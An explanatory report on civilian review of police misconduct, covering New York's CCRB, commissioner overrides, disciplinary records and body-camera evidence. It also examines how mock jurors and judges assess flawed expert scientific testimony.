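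A second study covered 217 cities from 1981 to 2015. Violent crime was lower and fewer police officers were killed in cities whose boards had broad powers, while violent crime was higher in cities whose boards had narrow powers. A weak board seems unlikely to cause violent crime. More likely, the cities differed in other ways, which may also explain the encouraging results. Neither study properly accounted for other changes over time, such as police reforms that a city introduced along with its board. The Council concludes that there is no rigorous research on whether civilian oversight works or which design is best.

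### What would a reasonable officer have done?

Civilians who review police use of force have to decide both whether it happened and whether it was justified. The US Supreme Court set out the main legal test in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went into a shop for orange juice, but hurried out when he saw a long queue. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers arrived and handcuffed him, and he ended up with a broken foot.

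The court ruled that force is lawful if a reasonable officer at the scene could have used it, given what the officers knew at the time. Judges and juries should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person was an immediate threat, and whether the person resisted or tried to escape. They must ignore what became clear only afterwards, such as Graham's need for sugar. The officer's motives don't matter. The ruling concerns lawsuits under the Constitution, but police departments often use a similar standard in their own rules, which civilian boards then apply.

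Civilians applying the test therefore have to see the event as a trained officer would have seen it. They can decide for themselves whether a man was holding a knife and how far away he stood. They will find it harder to judge how quickly he could have reached the officer, or whether a stun gun would have stopped him. For that they may need an expert, who will often be another police officer.

This also makes it hard for an outsider to challenge a mistake that the whole profession makes. If police academies teach officers to draw their guns too early, an officer who does so may seem reasonable. An auditor who examines training can question that lesson, but a panel judging one officer usually can't.

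In the eight cities, investigators sustained 1.9 per cent of allegations about force, 8.7 per cent of those about rudeness and 14.8 per cent of the rest. A test that gives officers the benefit of the doubt may explain part of this gap. A lack of proof may also contribute, since in these years there was often no video and investigators had to choose between two accounts.

### Police objections to civilian reviewers

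New York's police union, the Police Benevolent Association (PBA), calls the board's investigators underpaid amateurs and says many know nothing about the law or policing. It wants investigators to learn police tactics and board members to train in the kinds of situations officers face.

The union's criticism has some merit, as the Council on Criminal Justice also finds that members of boards with investigative roles don't always have suitable training. A reviewer who has never learned how officers restrain people is poorly placed to judge whether they could have used less force. New York's board, the CCRB, admits in its *Annual Report 2025* that it is losing experienced investigators because they have few chances of promotion.

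But much of the board's work requires less expertise than that. By the union's count, failing to hand over a business card, using rude words and misusing a body camera made up 42 per cent of the allegations the board substantiated against officers of the lowest rank in 2025. A civilian can usually judge such matters, though the union presents them as technicalities that waste the board's time. The camera cases may be an exception, since the union says officers sometimes have to delay turning the camera on for their own safety.

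The union also accuses the board of bias. It says board members are activists who approve whatever the investigators recommend, and points out that they overturned only 486 of 10,279 recommendations in 2025. But the union's table shows that 474 of those changes favoured the officer, which would be unlikely if the board were determined to punish the police. The board rejected 18 per cent of the investigators' findings against officers, but only 12 of their 7,637 findings in officers' favour.

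These figures don't show that the investigators were unbiased, because the board may have been correcting their bias. The union says it found several investigators who had published hostile statements about the police. If so, their cases deserve another review, but a few such cases wouldn't show that the agency's findings are generally wrong. The board may also have been too lenient. Critics elsewhere complain that civilians who work with officers for a long time adopt officers' views, though others become more hostile.

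Complaints are an unreliable count of misconduct by police officers, just as they are for doctors. The board receives one complaint for every 1,639 calls for police help, but this doesn't prove, as the union claims, that officers handle nearly all calls well. To test the reviewers, researchers could give the same files to civilians and to experienced officers from another city, without telling either group what the other had decided.

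### When the police commissioner disagrees

New York's board can only recommend a penalty. In the most serious cases, its own lawyers usually prosecute the officer, but the trial takes place before a police department official. The police commissioner can reject the verdict, change the penalty, or sometimes take over a case before trial.

Commissioners have used these powers often. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the board recommended its most serious form of discipline in about 600 cases between 2014 and 2018, and the commissioner departed from that recommendation in at least 260 of them. Edward Caban, commissioner for about a year until September 2024, kept the cases of 54 officers from going to trial. ProPublica notes that the public could not hear the evidence in those cases and that the department did not publish his decisions.

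How often the police commissioner agrees with the board depends greatly on who the commissioner is. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations* found that Commissioner Caban imposed the penalty the board recommended in 22.9 per cent of substantiated cases. Jessica Tisch, who took over later in 2024, did so in 77.8 per cent. The board's judgement can't have improved that much in a few months, so how often a commissioner overrules the board is a poor measure of how often the board is wrong.

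Many cases under Caban ended because of a deadline. The police must normally begin disciplinary action within 18 months of the incident. The board took an average of 476 days to complete a substantiated case, which left the police about ten weeks. In 2024 the police closed 890 cases on the grounds that the board's recommendation had come too late, though some of these cases had more than 60 days left. From January 2024 to May 2025, the period the auditors examined, the police closed 51.5 per cent of substantiated cases this way without reviewing them.

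The board contributed to the delays because it had too few investigators and several empty seats, and the police were sometimes slow to provide evidence. But the practice let the police set aside a finding without explaining why it was wrong. Tisch ended it in spring 2025. By the board's count, the share of cases in which the commissioner imposed at least the recommended penalty rose from 30 per cent in 2024 to 84 per cent in 2025.

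Part of this agreement may come from the board's use of the police department's penalty guidelines. The board adopted them in 2021 and departed from them in only nine cases in 2025. Following them makes its recommendations more consistent and easier for a commissioner to accept, but it also means the police largely decide how serious each kind of misconduct is.

Tisch still overruled the board in one of its most serious cases. The board had brought charges against Jonathan Rivera, a lieutenant who shot and killed Allan Feliz during a traffic stop. A police department trial found Rivera guilty in 2025, but Tisch refused to fire him. The commissioner still had the final say in July 2026 (Kim and Max, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani taps veteran Black leader to head NYPD watchdog*). As a candidate for mayor, Zohran Mamdani said the board should be able to discipline officers, but he later backed away from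 this. In October 2026, he ordered a review of how the police use force and promised the board more staff (Donaldson, 2026, *Mamdani orders NYPD to review use-of-force practices, increase transparency*).

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the commissioner. The Council on Criminal Justice argues that police executives should be mainly responsible for dealing with misconduct and should keep the power to fire officers. It would be hard to blame a chief for tolerating bad officers if somebody else decided whether they stayed. As a compromise, New York requires the commissioner to explain in writing any penalty lighter than the board recommended, which at least gives outsiders some reasons to examine.

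### Opening the disciplinary records

In May 2020, officers at a protest in Brooklyn pushed several people from behind, knocked at least one of them down and swore at another who was on the ground. The board took 13 months to finish its report and substantiated most of the allegations. By the end, two of the officers had retired and only one had received a formal penalty, the loss of ten days' holiday.

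Nahra could tell this story because New York repealed a law called section 50-a in June 2020. The state had passed it in 1976 to stop defence lawyers from using personnel files to attack police witnesses. Courts gradually extended it until the public could not learn even the outcome of a completed disciplinary case. Campaigners hoped officers would behave better once anyone could look up their records.

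Nahra tested this with an interrupted time series, which checks whether something changes suddenly at a particular date. The study covered 187 days, with 93 on either side of the repeal, and counted incidents of misconduct that the board later substantiated:

incidents that day = starting level + trend before the repeal + jump at the repeal + change in trend afterwards + other factors

The other factors were large protests, other police reforms passed that month and the number of arrests each day. Incidents fell by an estimated 1.66 a day after the repeal, with a standard error of 1.29. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4.2 to a rise of 0.9, so the repeal may have had no effect, but the study could also have missed a large one. When Nahra extended the period to 2018 to 2022, the estimated fall was more precise but smaller, at 0.91 incidents a day, and still not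 statistically significant.

The pandemic and the mass protests over the killing of George Floyd made police behaviour difficult to measure in the summer of 2020. The records also became public slowly, because a police union lawsuit did not fail until February 2021 and campaigners spent years in court to obtain many of the files. Officers may have guessed in June 2020 that nobody would see their records soon. If the repeal encouraged more people to complain, the extra complaints could have hidden an improvement in police behaviour.

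Nahra found that journalists published more investigations of police misconduct after the repeal. The protests probably explain part of the increase, but reporters also had records they could not have used before. Access is still far from complete. Nahra cites a finding that at least 88 per cent of the disciplinary cases in the police department's online database had disappeared at some point since May 2021, although some later reappeared.

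Open records can harm officers who did nothing wrong. The union complains that allegations stay public even after the board has found them false, whereas unproven allegations against teachers and lawyers in New York remain confidential. It has sued the board for publishing unproven claims of sexual misconduct, bias and lying, and it supports a bill to seal such records. But unproven complaints can reveal a pattern, as they did in Chicago. A law could keep them confidential while letting the board use them to decide which officers to investigate more closely.

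## Body cameras as evidence for civilian reviewers

Before police officers wore cameras, a civilian reviewer often had only the officer's account and the complainant's, and no good way to choose between them. Cameras add a direct record of the event but leave the reviewers and their rules much the same. If the reviewers then reach findings in more cases, some of their earlier difficulty must have come from missing evidence rather than from their lack of police experience.

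### What footage changed in New York

New York's police started testing body cameras on a large scale in April 2017. Roughly 1,300 officers wore them by that December, and by August 2019 all patrol officers did. The CCRB (2020) examined more than 300 fully investigated complaints for which it had received footage. The table combines the CCRB's figures with those in Gotham Gazette's *Initial Report Shows Benefits and Challenges of NYPD Body Camera Program*.

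| Outcome of full investigation | Without body camera footage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct substantiated | 13% | 31% |
| Officer exonerated | 20% | 30% |
| Decided on the merits | 37% | 76% |
| Unable to determine | 51% | 23% |

The board exonerates an officer when the event happened but broke no rule. A decision on the merits is any clear finding, including that the event never happened. The comparison groups differ slightly. The 13 and 51 per cent figures cover complaints with no video of any kind, while the exoneration rate was 20 per cent even when the board had video from another source.

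Findings for and against officers both became more common. If reviewers had only grown more suspicious of the police, exonerations should have fallen. The pattern looks more like an improvement in their ability to tell misconduct from proper conduct. But nobody knew independently which officers were guilty, so the figures show that reviewers reached more conclusions, not whether those conclusions were right.

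Two cases from the CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) show that footage can support either the complainant or the officer. One woman said an officer had grabbed her shirt and pulled her off the front steps of her building. The footage showed him taking her hand, after which she stood up and walked away by herself, and the board ruled her complaint unfounded. In the other case, a woman had called the police about a neighbour, and the footage showed an officer putting his foot in her doorway and going in after she told him not to. He had no warrant and there was no emergency, so the board found misconduct.

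Sound made a large difference. The board substantiated 56 per cent of discourtesy allegations with body camera footage, compared with 19 per cent without it. For offensive language, the shares were 37 per cent with footage and 15 per cent without. Ordinary surveillance cameras usually record no sound, so they can't show whether an officer swore at somebody.

But the complaints with footage were not a random sample. Between May 2017 and June 2019, the board received footage in only half of the roughly 4,000 cases in which it requested it. If officers who mistreat people tend to leave their cameras off, the filmed complaints contained less misconduct than the others, and the table understates how much footage helps. The bias could also run the other way. Officers may be more likely to turn on their cameras for a planned arrest than for a chance encounter on the street, and the arrest would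 probably be easier to investigate even without footage.

### The staggered arrival of cameras in Chicago

Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, had a better comparison. Chicago gave cameras to its patrol officers one police district at a time. Six of the 22 districts in the study got them in the summer of 2016, five between March and July 2017, and the other 11 in the last three months of 2017. The researchers could therefore compare the change in districts that had just received cameras with the change over the same months in districts still waiting for them:

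chance of a given finding = district's usual level + city's level that year + time of year + β × cameras in the district + details of the complainant and officer + chance

Here β is the effect of the cameras. The data covered 2,117 complaints from 2013 to 2020, all of them investigated by civilians.

| Finding | Before cameras | After cameras | Estimated effect of cameras (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
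| Not sustained (too little evidence) | 48.6% | 16.8% | −5.5 (not significant) |
| Sustained | 15.4% | 33.0% | +9.9 (significant only at the 10 per cent level) |
| Exonerated | 2.8% | 24.7% | −2.8 (not significant) |
| Unfounded | 33.2% | 25.5% | −1.6 (not significant) |

The raw figures resemble New York's, but most of the change disappears in the last column. Exonerations rose almost ninefold, yet the analysis attributes none of that rise to cameras. Much else changed in Chicago during these years, including the agency that investigated complaints. New York's simple comparison could mislead in a similar way, although it covered a shorter period.

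The estimated increase in sustained complaints is large, at about 64 per cent of the earlier rate, but uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 20 percentage points. Çubukçu and colleagues conclude that cameras significantly reduced dismissals for lack of evidence, but this rests on a second analysis that followed the effect over time. The estimated reduction was 12 percentage points in the second quarter after the cameras arrived, 17 in the third, almost exactly zero in the fourth and 11 in later periods. This uneven pattern suggests that the estimates are quite noisy.

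Neither outcome improved in the first quarter. The researchers point out that some early complaints concerned incidents from before the cameras arrived, but this can't explain three months without improvement, because people took only 11 days on average to complain. Investigators may have needed time to learn how to find and use the recordings.

The records also showed only whether a district had cameras, not whether one had captured the incident. A recording may therefore have a larger effect than these averages suggest.

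### Do cameras change who complains?

A new review board can attract weaker complaints, which lowers the share that are sustained. Body cameras might raise that share by discouraging weak complaints, without helping anyone detect misconduct.

Chicago's officers had to tell people when they were recording, so complainants may well have known that their own encounter was on camera, even though Çubukçu and colleagues think it unlikely that people knew whether their district had cameras. The researchers found that the racial mix of complainants stayed about the same, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the complaints were equally strong.

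Experiments elsewhere have found different effects of cameras on the number of complaints. In a trial in Rialto, California, complaints fell by about 90 per cent and the use of force by about half. A much larger trial in Washington, DC, randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear a camera or not and found no significant effect on either. If Chicago was more like Washington than Rialto, changes in who complained probably explain little of the result.

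### Racial disparities

Before body cameras, Chicago's investigators dismissed 53 per cent of Black people's complaints for lack of evidence, 50 per cent of Hispanic people's and 38 per cent of white people's. Afterwards, the figures were 18, 15 and 16 per cent, so the gap almost disappeared. In the adjusted analysis, cameras reduced these dismissals by 16 percentage points more for Black complainants than for white ones, although this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimate for Hispanic complainants was about the same size but not significant.

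Investigators may have been more willing to believe white complainants than Black complainants when they had only conflicting accounts to go on. If so, footage would help Black complainants most by giving investigators other evidence.

But the gap in sustained complaints remained. The share sustained rose from 10 to 31 per cent for Black complainants and from 21 to 45 per cent for white ones. The 45 per cent figure comes from only about 38 complaints, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, footage seems to have done more to equalise complainants' chances of getting a clear finding than their chances of having a complaint sustained.

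### New York's latest figures

New York's CCRB obtained body-camera footage in 93 per cent of its full investigations in 2025, up from 83 per cent a year earlier. Its *Annual Report 2024* shows that in the ten years before cameras, the board could not determine what had happened in 52 per cent of fully investigated complaints and could not identify 21 per cent of the accused officers. In 2024 those figures were 22 and 12 per cent. The board's 2025 tables show a further improvement, with a decision on the merits in 79 per cent of full investigations and at least one substantiated allegation in 48 per cent.

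Simple comparisons between cases with and without video now show very little, because few cases lack it. In December 2025, the board substantiated misconduct in 49 per cent of investigations with video and in none of those without it. But it completed 190 full investigations that month and found misconduct in 92, so at most four lacked video. The CCRB (2026) reported a similar contrast for June, with rates of 40 per cent and zero.

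The timing of the improvement also makes it harder to credit the cameras alone. According to the City of New York, the rate of decisions on the merits stayed below 55 per cent until the 2022 financial year, well after every patrol officer had a camera. The pandemic may have slowed investigations, and the board also had trouble getting the recordings.

Investigators also need time to watch footage, and a recording can't help a complainant if nobody watches it. In 2024 the board collected more than 7,500 hours of footage, which would take one investigator over four years to watch. The board was already short of investigators, and that year it closed 1,440 less serious complaints without a full investigation.

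### Who controls the recordings

In New York, the police department that employs the accused officer also holds the footage. During the first seven months of 2019, the department's average time to answer the civilian review board's requests rose from 20 to 42 business days. Prosecutors received unedited recordings almost automatically, within hours. By that summer the police were editing about two-thirds of the footage they gave the board, citing privacy laws that protect children and people receiving medical treatment, among others.

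A civilian board that must ask the police for recordings also has to trust them when they say none exist. The Brooklyn Eagle (2019) reported at least 18 cases that year in which the police said no footage existed and it later turned up. In one, somebody leaked the recording to a newspaper. The police may have searched carelessly rather than lied, but the board could not tell which, and it could not count the recordings that never surfaced.

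In November 2019, the police and the board agreed on deadlines for handing over footage and on a secure room where the board's investigators could search for it themselves. *Sharing Police Body Worn Camera Footage in New York City* (NYC Department of Investigation, 2021) found that the pandemic's effect on the city's budget had delayed the plan. The police still carried out every search and approved every request. The agreement set no time limit for finding a recording, so the deadlines applied only after the police had found it.

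The police had a legitimate reason to restrict some of the board's access. State law seals the records of certain arrests, and the department stored sealed and unsealed footage together, so it could not open the whole system to the board. But sealed arrests often begin with an unlawful stop, so the rule can keep reviewers from seeing footage in the cases where they most need it. The Department of Investigation recommended storing sealed footage separately, giving the board direct access to the rest, and keeping a log of who watched what.

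Chicago's civilian investigators can view footage directly on the same online system the police use, although they may need police help to find the right recording. New York's board was still requesting footage at the end of 2025, when 140 requests were outstanding and 33 had been pending for at least 90 days.

The NYPD must now publish some body camera footage within 30 days, as Cumming and Hernandez (2026) report in *NYPD body-worn camera footage policy standardized, must be released within 30 days*. The rule covers shootings that injure a civilian and other force that causes death or serious injury, which leaves out most incidents people complain about.

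### What the camera does not record

Access to footage doesn't help reviewers if the officer never turned on the camera. In Suffolk County, on Long Island, a civilian commission reviews investigations that the police have already finished. Newsday reports that officers had failed to turn on their cameras in 83 of the incidents it examined over 12 months. The commission agreed with the police in 87.4 per cent of its 268 cases, but it would not accept a finding that a complaint was unproven because a recording was missing. The police have since agreed to treat the failure to record as a separate allegation. This lets reviewers pursue that failure even when the original complaint can't be resolved, and gives officers less reason to leave their cameras off.

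New York's board found that some officers started recording late, stopped early or covered the lens, often with winter clothing. Cameras also fell off during chases and struggles, when the board most needed footage. Officers used phrases such as "I went Hollywood" to warn one another that they were recording. The police said they trained officers to give these warnings so that cameras did not pick up sensitive conversations. The board counted only 53 instances of camera misconduct in 2,033 cases with footage, but this count can't include officers who recorded nothing.

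Even a complete recording shows an event from only one angle. A camera on an officer's chest films the person in front of the officer but little of the officer, so a viewer may see a suspect's raised arm without seeing the shove that came before it. Viewers of a clear film may also disagree about whether it shows a crime. In 1991 a man on his balcony filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. Many people who saw the film on television expected convictions, and riots followed when a jury acquitted the officers. The acquittal doesn't prove that the jurors saw something different in the film, because they had also heard the officers' defence.

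### What film leaves to judgement

The board's 2025 figures show how often this happens with force allegations. It fully investigated 3,899 of them and could not determine what had happened in 11 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of allegations of offensive language. Yet it substantiated 6 per cent of the force allegations. In 56 per cent, it decided that the officer had used the force and that police guidelines allowed it.

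| Type of allegation, 2025 | Act took place | Board ruled it within guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 2,391 | 91% |
| Abuse of authority | 5,632 | 55% |
| Discourtesy | 666 | 48% |
| Offensive language | 80 | 6% |

Civilian reviewers can usually condemn an officer's slur on film without any help, but when they watch an officer push someone to the ground, they still have to decide whether a reasonable officer could have done the same, which the footage doesn't show. The 91 per cent figure may mean that officers mostly use force properly, that the guidelines are permissive, or that civilians defer to the police on tactics.

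Better footage could make expertise more important in force cases, though less important in complaints about rudeness. When reviewers could not establish what had happened, they seldom got as far as judging the officer's tactics, but with footage they usually do.

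## What jurors notice in a single expert's testimony

Civilians who judge a police officer's tactics may need an expert to explain them, and jurors often depend on experts too. Experts testified in 86 per cent of the 529 American civil trials covered by one survey. Jurors are also easier to test than medical boards or police reviewers, because researchers running an experiment write the expert's testimony themselves and so know whether it is sound.

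### How a mock jury works

In a mock-jury experiment, people read, hear or watch a trial that researchers have invented or adapted from real cases. Each person gets one of several versions at random. The versions differ only in the expert's evidence, which rests on a sound study in one and a flawed study in another. If people who get the sound evidence rate it higher than others rate the flawed evidence, they have shown sensitivity to its quality rather than just general scepticism.

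Mock-jury experiments leave out much of what happens in court. Nobody will go to prison or lose money because of a mock verdict. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that participants spent an average of 14 minutes on one experiment and eight on another, whereas real trials can last for weeks. Many experiments also omit jury deliberation. Others rely on students, although *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites a review that found negligible differences between students and other adults.

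A written summary may make flaws easier to find, because people can reread it. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, noted that surprisingly little research had checked whether simulations predict what real jurors do. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing how easily people notice different flaws than for estimating how many real jurors would miss them.

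### Four versions of one study

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave 223 people eligible for jury service in California a 16-page summary of a trial in which a ten-year-old girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse. A psychologist testified for the defence that suggestive questions can distort a child's memory, and that the police had asked the girl such questions. He described an experiment in which a medical student gave 200 ten-year-olds a check-up and an assistant later questioned them about it.

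| Version | How the psychologist ran his experiment |
|---|---|
| Sound | Half the children got neutral questions and half got misleading ones. Both sets covered the same mix of important and minor details. The assistant did not know what result he expected. |
| No control group | All the children got misleading questions. |
| Confound | The neutral questions covered only important details, such as what the medical student did. The misleading ones covered only minor details, such as what the room looked like. |
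| Experimenter bias | The assistant knew the purpose of the experiment and the expected result. |

People rated the evidence lower when the study lacked a control group than when it was sound. Neither a confound nor experimenter bias lowered their ratings significantly. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, which used a sexual harassment case.

The missing control group had only a small effect, and the verdicts did not differ between versions. The experiment does not prove that people failed to notice the confound and the bias, because the ratings for those versions also did not differ significantly from the ratings for the version without a control group. But the experiment had an 88 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it probably did not miss a large one.

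The participants had followed the testimony. When asked about the facts, 86 per cent of those who read the confounded version knew that only the children given misleading questions had been asked about minor details. In the biased version, 90 per cent knew that the assistant had been told what to expect. Most participants therefore knew the facts that revealed the flaw but didn't realise that those facts mattered.

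Jurors can fail to notice even that a study has no control group. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only people who enjoy demanding thought responded to this flaw. Another experiment that year found a difference only when a second expert criticised the study, and even then the difference did not reach statistical significance.

### Why a missing control group is easier to see

A juror can notice that a control group is missing just by asking "compared with what?" If researchers ask every child misleading questions and many make mistakes, nobody can tell how many would have made mistakes without them. People ask this question in daily life, such as when a friend credits a pill for the end of a cold. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reports that 60 per cent of American adults can recognise the value of a control group.

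A study with a confound still has a comparison group, so it passes a check for one. The juror has to see that the two groups differed in a second way and then work out whether that difference could have produced the result. Suppose children get 10 per cent of important details wrong and 30 per cent of minor ones, however the questions are worded. If the misleading questions were all about minor details and the others were all about important ones, the children asked misleading questions would make three times as many mistakes even though the wording had no effect.

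To recognize experimenter bias, a juror has to know from outside the testimony that an interviewer who expects mistakes may unintentionally encourage them, perhaps through her tone of voice. A juror who has never heard of this might even think it a good sign that the interviewer understood the experiment.

### Sample size and other signs of a good study

Lay people notice how many people took part in a study. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed about 180 lay people and 180 people with doctorates short criminal cases in two experiments. Each case came with a summary of memory research that favoured the suspect. When the research had about 1,000 participants instead of about ten, lay people's confidence in it rose from 53 to 68 points out of 100 in one experiment and from 54 to 65 in the other.

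Preregistering a study means recording its plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. It made no difference to lay people's confidence, which averaged 60 points with or without it. Lay people also gave no extra credit to replications, which repeat an earlier study, or to meta-analyses, which combine many studies. People with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than a single original study, but they also ignored preregistration. All participants had read a glossary of these terms and passed a test on it, so knowing the definitions was not enough to make lay people give these features extra credit.

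A large sample is a useful sign of quality because it makes a chance result less likely, but it does not remove a confound. If the psychologist had questioned 20,000 children instead of 200, his result would have been more precise but still confounded.

None of these features changed how guilty people thought the suspect was, even among those with doctorates. That may be reasonable, since a study of memory in general cannot show whether a particular witness was mistaken. Wiechert and colleagues warn that their cases were brief and contained little other evidence to weigh against the research.

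### Credentials and difficult language

Jurors who can't follow the evidence may judge the expert instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this with a one-hour video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. They varied the credentials of the worker's expert, who was always a professor but in some versions had a more impressive education, publication list and university.

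They also varied his language. In the simple version, he said that PCBs caused liver disease in animals. In the complex version, he spoke of "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the two versions conveyed the same information.

Impressive credentials made the expert more persuasive only when his language was complex. When people could understand him, they relied mainly on what he said. The experiment had 54 participants, with 12 to 16 for each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The video also left out cross-examination, in which a lawyer might have made him explain his terms.

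Credentials are most useful for ruling out people who know nothing about the subject, since a trained toxicologist is more likely than a passer-by to be right about PCBs. They help least with finding a flaw in a qualified expert's work, because most experts in court have good credentials and even a distinguished professor can present a study without a control group.

Clear language doesn't prove that an expert's evidence is good either, since Cooper and colleagues used the same evidence in the clear and complex versions of their expert's testimony. But it does let jurors examine that evidence. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) cites research in which complex language made mock jurors less likely to recognise flaws and more likely to rely on things like the expert's fee. Complex language may therefore help an expert whose study is weak.

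### Pay and publication

Lawyers often ask how much an expert is paid, to suggest that he is a "hired gun" who will say whatever the client wants. Like the other interests Goldman discussed, a fee doesn't help a juror choose between two experts who are both paid, and a juror can't tell from it how anyone ran a study. Some jurors recognize this. When Salerno and colleagues recorded 32 mock juries' discussions, they counted 31 comments that used an expert's pay as a reason to believe or doubt him, and 27 that dismissed it as irrelevant.

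Publication in a peer-reviewed journal should be a better sign because other scientists have checked the work, though reviewers miss flaws too. In a 1999 experiment, mock jurors thought better of a study if it had been published, but the result was not replicated in a later experiment.

McAuliff and Duckworth found that when the defence expert's study had no control group, participants thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if the study had been published, so publication hurt the side that relied on it. Perhaps participants expected more of published work. But the effect appeared on only one of the measures and may have been due to chance.

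### What real jurors say and ask

Interviews with real jurors give a more favourable picture. For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003), Ivković and Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and concluded that the jurors had considered both the expert and the content of the testimony. But people don't always know what persuaded them, and a juror might be reluctant to admit trusting a witness because of his university.

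Jurors' behaviour during trials is better evidence. Arizona lets jurors ask witnesses questions, and Shari Diamond and her colleagues examined 50 civil trials there. Hans reports that jurors asked the experts 257 questions, and only about 15 concerned credentials or experience. A third of the questions were about what had caused the injury or loss, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. Jurors showed the same interest in substance in their recorded discussions.

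The Arizona findings show that jurors try to assess the evidence. This is compatible with the experiments, in which trying was often not enough and the mock jurors who missed the confound had also paid attention.

### Do judges do better?

American judges are supposed to keep unreliable science away from jurors. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other things, whether an expert's theory can be tested, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. Many state courts apply similar rules.

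Few judges have the training to evaluate expert testimony. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed state judges in 2001 and found that only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability and 4 per cent understood error rates. Yet in an earlier survey, nearly 80 per cent of judges said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges a description of a sexual harassment case and of the study an expert wanted to present, and asked whether they would allow it.

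| Study | Judges who would admit it | Judges who would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17% | 83% |
| No control group | 11% | 89% |
| Confound | 17% | 83% |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | 76% |

The judges excluded flawed studies 76 to 89 per cent of the time, but they also excluded sound ones 83 per cent of the time. The differences were not statistically significant, so the judges were rejecting this kind of evidence whether or not it was sound.

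Lawyers did no better with similar materials. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reports that 95 per cent would have asked the judge to exclude the study, whatever its quality. In their plans for cross-examining the expert, they questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed studies' designs.

Judges and juries could agree and both be wrong if judges miss the same flaws as jurors, so these results also affect how reassuring their agreement is. In a classic American study, they reached the same verdict in 78 per cent of trials, and Hans points out that they disagree no more often when the evidence is complex. She takes this as a sign that juries seldom go wrong because they misunderstood the evidence.

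McAuliff and Duckworth suggest that jurors may assume an expert is reliable because the judge let him testify. If so, a judge who fails to detect bad science and admits it may also lead jurors to trust it more and examine it less carefully.

### Cross-examination

The Supreme Court expected cross-examination to expose any bad science that judges let through. In experiments, its success has depended on the flaw. In a 2015 experiment by Austin and Kovera, a lawyer who asked scientifically informed questions helped mock jurors recognise a missing control group. Similar questioning did not help jurors in a 1999 experiment, where the expert's study did not measure what it was meant to, or in a 2019 one, where a psychological test gave inconsistent results. Cross-examination may therefore help most with the flaw that jurors are already most likely to notice.

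Salerno and colleagues tested what lawyers should ask experts about. They had 192 students listen to a trial over PCBs and cancer in which one side's expert had a sound study and the other's had a weak one. The weak study had no control group and used unrealistic doses. In every version, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half of the students also heard a lawyer point out the weak study's flaws. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after discussing the case in juries of six.

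| | Credentials and pay only | Flaws in the weak study as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sound expert, before discussion | 4.64 | 4.52 |
| Weak expert, before discussion | 4.88 | 4.45 |
| Sound expert, after discussion | 4.76 | 5.07 |
| Weak expert, after discussion | 4.36 | 3.52 |

Before the discussion, the students rated the two experts about equally, whether or not they had heard about the flaws. Afterwards, those who had heard about the flaws rated the sound expert 1.55 points higher than the weak one, compared with 0.40 points among the others. Trust in the sound expert rose while trust in the weak one fell, so the students had become more sensitive to the difference between them, not just more sceptical.

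### Deliberation

Discussion seems to have helped the students in that experiment use what the lawyer had told them. Among students who had not heard the questions about flaws, discussion may even have harmed those who don't enjoy demanding thought, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. The verdicts are weaker evidence that discussion helped. Students' average confidence in the verdict that fitted the sound study rose by about the same amount during discussion whether or not they had heard about the flaws, and only a more detailed analysis showed a benefit specific to those who had. Of the 32 juries, 13 agreed on that verdict, and the rest chose the opposite one or could not agree within half an hour.

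Eighty per cent of the juries' comments about the experts concerned the content of the testimony. Student jurors who favoured the sound expert were more persuasive when they also mentioned things like his credentials, even though the researchers had made sure these were no guide to quality. A juror who has found the real flaw may still need a simpler argument to convince the others.

Deliberation also spreads knowledge. Hans and her colleagues showed mock jurors a trial with difficult DNA evidence and tested their understanding before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education gained the most. But jurors can share only what at least one of them knows, so if none of them has heard of experimenter bias, talking for longer won't reveal it.

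### Instructions and other aids

A judge could tell jurors what to look for, but this may not change their verdicts. IMS Legal, a firm that advises lawyers on trials, describes an experiment in which mock jurors learned about features such as control groups, yet their verdicts did not depend on whether the research was valid. In a recent experiment by LaBat and colleagues, which Wiechert and colleagues cite, more thorough training made jurors better at telling good forensic testimony from bad but left their verdicts unchanged.

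The training may have worked even if the verdict doesn't change, because jurors also consider the other evidence, and a verdict of guilty or not guilty can't show a small loss of confidence in one witness. An unchanged verdict is more worrying when the expert's opinion is most of the case, as it often is when a tribunal has to decide whether a doctor's treatment was competent.

Aids for jurors have had mixed results. In the DNA experiment, jurors understood more when they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions did not help, perhaps because the trial lasted only an hour. These aids help people follow what an expert says, but an expert who omits a flaw from his testimony will also omit it from his slides.

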